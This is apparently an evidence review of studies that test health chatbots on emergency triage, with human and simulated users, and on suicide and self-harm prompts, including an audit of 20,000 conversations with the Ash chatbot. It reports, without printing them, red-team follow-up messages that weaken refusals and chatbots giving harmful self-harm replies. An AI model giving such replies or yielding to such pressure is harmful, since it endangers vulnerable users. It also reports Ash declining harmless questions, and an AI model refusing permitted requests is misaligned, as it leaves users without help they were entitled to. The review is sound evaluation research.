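Editors at *Nature Medicine* recommended adding any available data on actual use of ChatGPT Health. In the published peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that no such data were available for their evaluation, and they reframed the study as a stress test. One referee objected that real users write long, unstructured messages and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled these. Another said the prompts did not represent real patients and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely.

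The authors defended the format because standardised prompts let them isolate the effect of a relative's remark from differences in writing style, and fixed answer letters avoid subjective judgements about what a reply recommends. They also argued that the vignettes were an easy test. The information was complete and well organised, so a chatbot that failed on them was unlikely to do better with real users' incomplete messages. On this view, the real failure rate is probably at least 52%. They acknowledged the limits of forced choice and said they had not tested other wordings.

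Their own results only partly support the lower-bound argument. Removing the measurements made ChatGPT Health worse at recognising non-urgent cases, but it did not lead to more missed emergencies. In the emergency cases, 56% of responses under-triaged the patient with measurements and 47% did so without them, a difference that could easily be chance. All five failures in the ketoacidosis case occurred when ChatGPT Health had the laboratory results. Real messages can still be worse in other ways, and the people who write them can misread the reply.

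The referees and authors also disagreed about how often people would consult the chatbot in a true emergency. One referee thought they would call an ambulance first. The authors answered that the product is available at all hours and accepts urgent questions, and that even rare failures can harm people when so many use it. Both points are reasonable, but neither side had data on how many emergencies reach ChatGPT Health.

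### Changing the format

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments whose results support different conclusions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published the first in March 2026. In the October version, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues added the second and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores triage accuracy.

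The first experiment put 17 scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction, to five models. Accuracy rose from 63.6% under exam-style constraints to 70.1% when the models answered natural messages freely. The largest differences came from an asthma emergency, which each model answered 25 times per format:

| Model | Emergency care, forced choice | Emergency care, free text |
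|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6/25 | 25/25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25/25 | 25/25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25/25 | 25/25 |

The researchers also changed one instruction at a time on a small set of asthma and ketoacidosis prompts. Forbidding questions or limiting the length of the explanation made no difference to GPT-5.2, which gave 5 correct answers out of 10 each time. Letting it answer in free text raised the score to 10 out of 10. Having to answer with a letter therefore seems to have caused GPT-5.2's failures on these prompts.

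The results were different when the researchers used the original prompts, running word for word all 16 symptom-only variants of each of the two emergencies in the *Nature Medicine* study. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in every variant of both cases, despite the forced choice. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma variants and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis variants, although it had been right every time in the other asthma case. The relatives' remarks explain much of the shortfall. Across the two cases, Claude Opus was right in 13 of the 16 variants without the remark and 3 of the 16 with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues had found no such effect on clear cases in ChatGPT Health, so one product's resistance to these remarks is weak evidence of another's.

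The second experiment used all 60 original vignettes, without the relatives' remarks or the obstacles to care, and tested six models in four formats. A doctor checked the versions written in patients' words. Two LLM judges assigned a letter to each free-text reply. The last column covers only the four vignettes the 52% is based on, which are the two versions each of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

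| Message | Answer | Correct, all vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time free text did slightly worse than the original prompt overall and much worse in the emergencies. Accuracy was highest when the messages were natural and the model had to answer with a letter. The two experiments used different cases, and the first had changed several instructions at once, so that experiment could not isolate the effect of natural language.

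Scoring explains part of the reversal. When the models answered the rewritten emergency messages in free text, every reply that the judges marked as under-triage received a C, meaning care within 24–48 hours. In the symptom-only ketoacidosis case, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. The judges scored the main recommendation and ignored the conditions, so they marked "get seen today" as a C. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose emergency care every time.

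Of all the free-text replies, 60% made going to an emergency department depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. A single-turn test ends before the patient can answer. The safety of the advice may then depend on whether the patient owns a ketone meter, uses it and can find a doctor that evening.

A doctor on the team rated 20 of 23 sampled replies as safe and doubted that the asthma patient needed emergency care. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 failures in the original study were defensible advice. The original panel had three doctors and cited guidelines for its answer, so one dissenting opinion is not enough to overturn it, but it shows how much the 52% figure depends on a single disputed case.

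Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't claim that chatbots are safer in real use. They tested models through programming interfaces, not ChatGPT Health, and every conversation stopped after one reply. They also caution that the models wrote a new reply for each format, so the experiments can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

### How much is the product and how much is the test

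Another system under-triaged emergencies less often on the same prompts, which suggests that the forced choice alone did not cause the 52%. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the original study, put all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that searches medical literature before answering. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergency responses, all of them to prompts without measurements, and the relatives' remarks had no significant effect. It over-triaged 68.0% of the non-urgent responses for which it gave a recommendation, close to ChatGPT Health's 64.8%.

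The six models in the second re-test also missed fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health when given the original prompt. But they saw only the plain variant of each vignette, which makes the gap less certain. On that variant, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes. Still, across all variants, it under-triaged the asthma patient whose vignette included measurements in 13 of 16 responses, while the other models recommended emergency care for that patient in all 12 runs. This suggests a weakness in ChatGPT Health or its underlying model, in addition to any effect of the format.

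The underlying model is a plausible cause. According to the original study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models on 527 clear cases from five sources, including the *Nature Medicine* vignettes. GPT-5-mini under-triaged 16.5% of these cases in the forced-choice format, the highest rate among the eight proprietary models. Some of the cases were non-urgent, so this is not a rate of missed emergencies.

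*AcuityBench* also has the broadest evidence on the format effect. All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more when they answered freely instead of choosing a letter. Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged 7.1% of cases in forced choice and 25.6% in free text. In emergencies, the free-text replies often opened with softer advice, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the reasons to go to an emergency department. An LLM judge scored these replies too, and it agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

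Experiments on smaller models suggest where the effect arises. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), the researchers ran the 60 vignettes on three models whose internal activity they could inspect. One version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 17 percentage points higher with free text than with multiple choice, while a larger version scored 10 points lower. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect from each model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. The classifiers worked almost perfectly while the model was processing the case, whichever format it had to answer in, but less well when it chose a letter. A wrong letter therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model failed to detect the emergency.

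Systems given identical prompts had very different failure rates, so the forced-choice format alone does not explain the 52%. That figure is also not a lower bound for chatbots in general, because changing the format could raise or lower the failure rate depending on the model and the case. The test is more useful for finding a specific weakness, such as advice to wait when an asthma attack is getting worse, than for estimating how often users receive dangerous advice.

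### A psychiatric test with more emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of emergencies and found a much lower failure rate. A language model wrote 112 psychiatric vignettes, 28 at each of four levels of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model rewrote each vignette as a single message from the patient or someone close to them. The messages were typically about 560 words long and contained every fact needed for triage. Each of the 15 chatbots then responded to the messages by choosing one of four letters.

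The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). When the researchers instead defined an emergency as a vignette that at least 75% of its clinician raters considered one, the figure was 35 of 430, or 8.1%. Of the 786 wrong answers, 23 were the under-triaged emergencies from the first count and the other 763 were too urgent. The chatbots were right in only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health had done best in the middle of its scale.

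When they failed, the chatbots had often identified that a patient was deteriorating badly, but advised assessment within 24–48 hours because there was no active suicidal intent, current violence or other classic sign of an emergency. As in the asthma case, the absence of one alarming sign seems to have outweighed signs that the patient was getting worse.

In this study, removing the forced choice made little difference. In a second run, the researchers left out the triage instructions and asked for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek care. The chatbots recommended immediate assessment in 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% in the first run. The result may differ from those of the other studies because a single sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that lowered their free-text scores.

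The 5.5% and 52% figures can't be used to compare psychiatric and physical emergencies fairly, because the models, cases and definitions of urgency differ. The psychiatric figure is based on 28 emergency vignettes, compared with four for the physical one, but the psychiatric messages were far more complete than many real ones are likely to be. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot assistants and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

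### The missing data on real triage advice

No published study appears to have used ChatGPT Health's logs to examine the triage advice it gives real users, or tracked what those users did. An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a British magazine for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product and that the company continually updates the model. The re-tests support the objection to the study's format, but they don't show that the advice is better in typical use.

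OpenAI's public figures show only how much people use ChatGPT for health questions. Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026) cites the company's claim that over 40 million people ask such questions every day. This figure doesn't show how many of them have an emergency, how often the advice is wrong or how many follow it.

*AcuityBench* also includes the nearest public substitute, real posts from the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. In forced choice, the 12 models averaged 61.1% accuracy on the clear cases among these posts and 72.2% on those from the *Nature Medicine* study. That fits the original authors' view that real messages are harder, although the two sets contain different mixes of urgency. The posters were also writing to doctors, so even this comparison doesn't include a real patient's conversation with a chatbot.

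## The Oxford trial: the same scenarios with and without human users

The re-tests of ChatGPT Health changed the wording of the cases and the format of the answers, but every message still came from a researcher or a language model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Oxford, added human users. They gave the same ten medical scenarios directly to three models and to members of the public who could consult those models. The difference between the two sets of results shows how much a test without users can miss.

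### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which covered common conditions ranging from mild ones, such as a cold or hay fever, to dangerous ones, such as a blood clot in the lungs or a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers combined their lists. The scenarios also described the patient's lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered.

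Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named every condition they thought relevant to that choice.

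The researchers also pasted the full scenarios into each model and asked it the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

### How people did with a chatbot

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
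| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the models did far worse at naming conditions and somewhat worse at choosing a course of action.

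None of the three chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing a course of action. The control group did better at identifying conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the chatbot users named one, just under half of the control group would have done so at those odds.

The models alone did about 60 percentage points better than their users at naming conditions. Safety depends more on what a person does next, and the models alone were only about 12 points better at choosing that, partly because they were often wrong too. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at this choice than its users.

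The scoring may also have widened the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score. Answers that named more conditions were therefore more likely to be counted as correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

The share of wrong choices includes some that were not dangerous, because participants had to match the doctors' choice exactly. Sending someone with a cold to a GP counted as wrong, just as leaving someone with a brain haemorrhage at home did. But people in all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency, which is the more dangerous kind of error. People in the GPT-4o group were still more willing than the controls to recommend chatbots for medical purposes.

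### Where the information was lost

Averaged across the three models, 95% of the answers the models gave alone included a relevant condition, but one came up in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. The next drop, from conversations to participants' final answers, was larger, and no more than about 34% of those answers included a relevant condition.

To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the information the model needed. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or unprompted, but in the other nine the user never did. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came, and the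 model suggested indigestion.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. That claim goes beyond what the transcripts show. An incomplete first message is normal in medicine, and doctors are trained to ask for the rest. Bean made the same point to the newspaper, arguing that chatbots should ask follow-up questions instead of relying on users to write a perfect prompt.

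The models also made errors. In two of the transcripts, a model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model gave the user part of an American phone number and also recommended calling the Australian emergency line.

The researchers' most extreme example of inconsistency comes from two GPT-4o users with the brain haemorrhage scenario. Both reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second user had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important sign of this kind of bleed, so a more urgent reply was justified. But resting in a dark room was poor advice even without that detail, because meningitis,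 which GPT-4o named in its reply to the second user, can cause all three of the symptoms that the first user reported.

Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were hardly able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

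Models that did well at one stage did not necessarily do well at the next. Command R+ was the weakest of the three when tested without users, but it mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of conversations, although that lead is within the margin of error. Its users then named the fewest relevant conditions per answer (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for GPT-4o's users).

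### Exam questions did not predict the results

Bean and colleagues then checked whether two cheaper tests could have predicted how well people would do in the trial. They added both tests after registering the trial's plan, to help explain its results.

The first used MedQA, a popular set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, and scored each model on the questions for each scenario. They then compared each exam score with the human users' accuracy for the same model and scenario, which gave 30 pairs. The exam score was higher in all 30 pairs for conditions and in 26 for the course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

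Bean and colleagues found that exam scores for a scenario were largely uncorrelated with how well users did on it. A correlation would have made the exam useful even if its scores were too high. Some of the scores came from very few questions, six for the tinnitus scenario and ten for the brain haemorrhage, and random error in such small sets makes any real correlation harder to detect. That error can't explain the size of the gap between exam scores and users' results, though. Identifying the condition in a textbook case is a different task from getting the facts out of a person who doesn't know which ones matter.

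### Simulated users predicted people only weakly

For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users and had GPT-4o play the patient in every conversation. They told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, put the scenario into everyday language, keep messages short and invent no symptoms. It consulted one of the three models and then answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

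The simulated users chose the right course of action in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%. The first figure is almost the same as the models' 56.3% without users, so the simulation reproduced none of the human users' difficulty in deciding what to do. It reproduced more than half of the drop in naming conditions.

To find out whether simulated and human users struggled with the same scenarios, the researchers fitted a line for each model across the ten scenarios:

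human accuracy = a + b × simulated accuracy

The slope, b, is the number of points by which human accuracy rises for each extra point of simulated accuracy. With a slope of 1, if simulated users did 20 points better in one scenario than in another, people would also do 20 points better on average. The simulated users might still score higher than people overall, but by a constant amount that researchers could subtract. With a slope of 0, the simulated scores would not help predict which scenarios people would find hard. The table shows the slopes with their 95% confidence intervals.

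| Model consulted | Course of action | Relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

All six intervals exclude 1, and only GPT-4o's slope for the course of action is clearly above 0. For conditions, results from the simulated users did not help predict where people would fail.

The slopes for the course of action are harder to interpret because the simulated users hardly varied between runs. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they were right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten. When nearly every simulated score is 0% or 100%, the slope is roughly the difference in human accuracy between the scenarios that simulated users always got right and those they always got wrong. For GPT-4o, people did about 33 percentage points better in the first group, so the simulations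 could help somewhat in finding dangerous scenarios. A slope of 1 was practically impossible, because it would have required people to be unanimous too.

The simulated users probably varied so little because all ten runs used the same model with the same instructions. The human participants noticed different symptoms and asked different questions, and one deliberately withheld information to check the chatbot's suggestions later. Giving each simulated user a different personality and level of knowledge might restore some of this variety, but the trial did not test that.

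Each line compares scenarios within one model, so this analysis doesn't show whether tests with simulated users can identify the safer of two models. Three models would also be too few to answer that question.

### Pretend patients, old models and ten scenarios

Reiter's objection to trials with pretend patients applies here because none of the participants had the symptoms they described. Reiter reports seeing real patients in other settings behave differently from people acting as patients. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, raised a similar concern in The Star.

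Participants were only pretending to be ill, which could have made their results better or worse than those of real patients. A person with gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover. Real patients also have more reason to read a long reply carefully than someone paid £2.25. But the participants had a clear written account of the symptoms, and they were neither frightened nor in pain. The control group was pretending too, so pretence can't explain why chatbot users did no better than the controls, unless it harms chatbot conversations more than web searches.

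Bean and colleagues reply that vignettes limited the risk to participants and allowed a fair comparison between groups. They acknowledge that the trial leaves out the urgency and stress that real patients feel. They recommend moving to more realistic tests once chatbots succeed with scenarios, a step that some clinical pilots have since taken.

The trial tested models from 2024, and OpenAI has since phased out the version of GPT-4o it used. A company spokesperson told the New York Times that current models are significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. The researchers agree that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, and they call their results a lower bound on performance. But they are unsure whether people would do better with those models, or whether the gap between the models' performance and their users' would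 grow. Their results justify this doubt, because the models on their own identified relevant conditions in 95% of cases, yet people who used them did not benefit.

The trial is also limited by having only ten scenarios. With 600 responses per group, the percentages are fairly precise for these ten, but another ten could have produced quite different results. This affects the prediction tests most, because each line is based on only ten points. Bean and colleagues chose conditions that vary in urgency to make the results more robust, and they warn that rare conditions or unusual symptoms might give different results.

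### Has the gap narrowed with newer models?

No published trial appears to have repeated the full comparison with 2026 models. Two registered trials come close, but neither seems to have published results.

The larger study, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, enrolled 6,360 people. Each read one of 48 vignettes, answered without help, then answered again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models alone and to 33 doctors. This design would largely answer the objection about ten scenarios, and the unaided first answers would show what each tool added. But the researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six with the chatbot, which could leave more careful participants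 in the chatbot group.

Capital Medical University's *Improving the Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026) describes a trial planned for June and July 2026 with 525 people, who would use ChatGPT, Gemini or sources without AI. Some would first get three minutes of training in describing symptoms. If incomplete messages cause much of the problem, the training should help.

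Tests without human participants suggest that newer models ask more questions but still tend to give advice too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that opened with vague messages such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". With no special instructions, the models' first reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in 8 of 12 runs. In 9 of 12, it also offered self-care advice before the patient had answered anything.

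The patient with the sore leg had a swollen calf after a long journey, much like the woman in the earlier example. All three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain before asking about the risk of a clot. Someone who stopped reading at the suggested treatment might take a painkiller and go to work.

A short instruction to ask questions first removed the early advice in all 12 runs. It was less successful at getting the models to ask for the decisive facts. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to a vomiting patient who turned out to have diabetes and had skipped insulin. Hua and colleagues tested only four cases, using scripts and a simulated patient, so they can't show whether people would have made better decisions.

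*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from people with real symptoms. Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five chatbots. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, and the other four asked for more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the four interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. The two that followed a standard medical interview included the right diagnosis in their top five in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for the two that chose their own questions.

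Breda and colleagues attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information, which a better interview could reduce. But more of the relevant conditions were lost after the model had mentioned them, when users left them out of their answers, and a better interview doesn't ensure that users pick the right suggestion from a list of five. *SymptomAI* scored the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion or decision about where to seek care. Newer designs may therefore get better information from users, but nobody appears to have measured whether users now choose better among the suggestions.

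## Suicide and self-harm prompts compared with 20,000 real conversations

The Oxford trial couldn't show how chatbots respond to people with real problems because its participants were acting. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, with published prompts about suicide and self-harm, and also reviewed 20,000 real conversations between Ash and its users.

### Two sets of scripted prompts

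McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the sets, 30 questions about suicide, for *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. Clinicians rated the risk of each question from very low to very high. A question about which state has the highest suicide rate was rated very low risk, and the very-high-risk questions were about the lethality of methods. 404 Media reports that in October 2024 the researchers put each question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using cloud services for developers. They recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

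According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, the OpenAI and Anthropic models answered every very-low-risk question directly, and none of the three models answered the very-high-risk ones. HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct answer were not significantly different for low-, medium- or high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of the OpenAI model's.

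The other set comes from *Fake Friend* (2025), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harms. Its researchers wrote 60 prompts that a vulnerable teenager might send, 20 each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse. They sent each prompt to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's API and labelled a reply harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. By this standard, 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful.

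Only 36 of the 60 prompts ever produced a harmful reply, and those 36 did so in 638 of their 720 attempts, or 89%. The overall rate of 53% therefore depends mostly on which prompts the researchers wrote, and sending each one 20 times added little information. The prompts range from fairly innocent questions, such as which foods relieve stress, to outright requests for dangerous instructions.

The researchers also typed the prompts into ChatGPT itself, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. In ChatGPT, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful reply, more than through the programming interface, even though the researchers tried each prompt 20 times there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the product may make it more compliant. But the prompts in the product were also part of long conversations in which researchers pushed back against refusals, which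 could explain the difference.

OpenAI has made the opposite argument about a later test by the same group. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 63 of the researchers' 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52. According to Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the programming interface, which lacks some of the product's safeguards, and that the results did not reflect improvements made in early October 2025. Those improvements may have made the product safer than the bare model, but the earlier results with GPT-4o show that nobody can assume so. The test is also weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o, because a gap of 11 replies in 120 could be chance.

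### How Ash and six general models did

Stamatis and colleagues gave McBain's 30 questions and 30 of the Center's prompts to Ash and six general-purpose models, 100 times each. After each reply to the Center's prompts, they sent a follow-up message of a kind known to weaken refusals. GPT-4o scored all the replies, including those to the follow-ups. The table shows the percentage of replies that were direct or harmful.

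| Model | Direct, very high risk | Direct, very low risk | Direct, all 30 questions | Harmful, first reply | Harmful, second reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.2 | 5.3 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 100 | 54.4 | 20.3 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13.7 | 100 | 67.6 | 52.0 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 100 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 35.8 | 19.1 | 17.2 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 52.5 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 33.5 |
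| Kimi K2 | 0 | 63.0 | 26.7 | 25.1 | 75.7 |

Ash gave the fewest harmful replies. Its low rate of direct answers is harder to interpret, because it avoided harmless questions too. It almost never directly answered a question about national suicide statistics. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, Ash answered directly in 25% of runs, while the other models did so in 74% to 100%.

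A direct answer can also be the right one. Ash answered medium-risk questions directly in 183 of 1,000 runs, all on two questions asking what a person with suicidal thoughts should do. Stamatis and colleagues nevertheless included the 11.3% in a range of rates for "enabling or harmful content" in the abstract of their paper's first version. They corrected this in the revised version, where they describe directness as "a behavioral profile, not by itself a safety measure" and acknowledge that Ash may simply avoid the subject.

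The Center's prompts measure harmful content more directly, but the general models rank differently on the first reply than on the second. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest harmful rate of the six on the first reply and the fourth lowest on the second. On the suicide and self-harm prompts alone, Ash's harmful rate rose from 0.4% on the first reply to 10% on the second, about the same as Gemini's 10.5%.

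The choice of prompts mattered even more. The researchers also ran SimpleSafetyTests, an older set of plainly unsafe requests. On its prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, Ash gave one unsafe reply in 2,000 and the other six models gave none. GPT-5.1 therefore failed 0% of the time on one published test and 52% on another. GPT-5's 20% is also far below the 53% the Center had reported, perhaps because Stamatis and colleagues used fewer prompts and a different scorer. To find out whether scripted tests predict real use, one would first have to choose which of these figures to compare with it.

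### From 20,000 conversations to three misses

Ash has two ways of responding to someone at risk. The conversational model can offer crisis resources, such as a suicide helpline number. A separate safety classifier screens the user's messages and displays a banner with those resources when it detects a risk. The audit checked whether people who mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-injury received help from at least one of the two.

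Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. An LLM judge assessed each conversation four times and flagged 800 as possibly involving suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these. Two clinical psychologists read the other 344, and a third settled their disagreements.

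The psychologists confirmed a risk in 80 of the 344 conversations. In 77 of these, the conversational model had offered crisis resources even though the classifier had missed the risk. The three users who received none had mentioned self-injury without suicidal intent, so the audit found no suicidal user whom Ash had failed to direct to help.

This process could miss a conversation if both the judge and the classifier failed to flag it. It also became less sensitive between the two batches. In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a conversation to the psychologists, but in December it took three, because the lower threshold had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could read. The judge's instructions warned about the dangers of both false alarms and missed cases, but also stated that the detection system had not flagged the conversation. That statement was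 false for the 456 conversations the classifier had caught, and it could have made the judge less likely to find risk.

### Working the denominators

The three misses can produce very different failure rates.

| Denominator | Conversations | Share with no crisis resources |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations in the audit | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the LLM judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Read by the psychologists | 344 | 0.87% |
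| Confirmed by the psychologists | 80 | 3.75% |

The highest rate is 250 times the lowest. The first version's abstract gives the first two rates. The revised version's methods section defines the main measure as a share of the confirmed cases, which would make that measure 3.75%.

The failure rate that matters to a user in danger is the share of at-risk conversations in which Ash fails. Dividing the failures by all 20,000 conversations understates this rate, because most users said nothing about suicide or self-injury and needed no crisis resources. Using 800 also understates it, since 264 of the 344 conversations that the psychologists read were false alarms. Using only the other 80 leaves out everyone the classifier correctly caught, whose conversations are among the 456 that the psychologists did not read. The failure rate was between 0.56%, if all 456 involved a real risk (for a total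 of 536 at-risk conversations), and 3.75%, if none did.

As a second check, Stamatis and colleagues drew 600 conversations at random from the full 20,000 and gave them to clinicians who did not know the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six, and all six users had received crisis resources. That 1% rate suggests about 200 at-risk conversations in the whole audit, although the sample is compatible with anything from about 75 to 430. Three misses in 200 is a failure rate of 1.5%, but the true rate could be higher because the audit may have overlooked other misses.

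By the rule of three, zero misses in the random sample of 600 conversations means that Ash fails in at most about 0.5% of all conversations. This bound offers little reassurance because only 1% of conversations involved a risk, so even a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would fail in only 1% of all conversations.

For at-risk conversations, the sample size is six, not 600. The rule of three is inaccurate for such a small number, but the exact formula behind it gives:

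1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

Ash could therefore fail up to 39% of users at risk and still have a reasonable chance of passing this check. With the more cautious two-sided 95% interval, the upper bounds are 0.6% of all conversations and 46% of at-risk ones. The larger audit found few misses, which suggests that Ash's actual failure rate is much lower, but the random sample adds little evidence about users at risk. Lowering the upper bound for these users to 1% would take a random sample of about 30,000 conversations.

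### Why the test and the audit are not like for like

In the abstract of the first version, Stamatis and colleagues wrote that failure rates were far higher on the suicide and self-injury tests than in real use, and gave Ash's range on the tests as 0.4% to 11.27%. The 11.27% is the share of direct answers, many of which were harmless or helpful. The 0.4% is the share of harmful first replies to the Center's self-harm prompts, and it is almost identical to the 0.38% of flagged conversations that ended without crisis resources. Whether the tests exaggerated the danger therefore depends on the test result and denominator chosen.

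Even the match between 0.4% and 0.38% means little, because the two figures measure different failures. A reply fails the test if it contains harmful content, while a conversation fails the audit if the user receives no crisis resources. A chatbot that gave someone dangerous information under a banner with a helpline number would therefore pass the audit. A chatbot that responded sensibly to a remark about self-injury that happened years ago, without mentioning a helpline, might fail. Stamatis and colleagues themselves caution against judging safety only by whether a reply contains helpline text.

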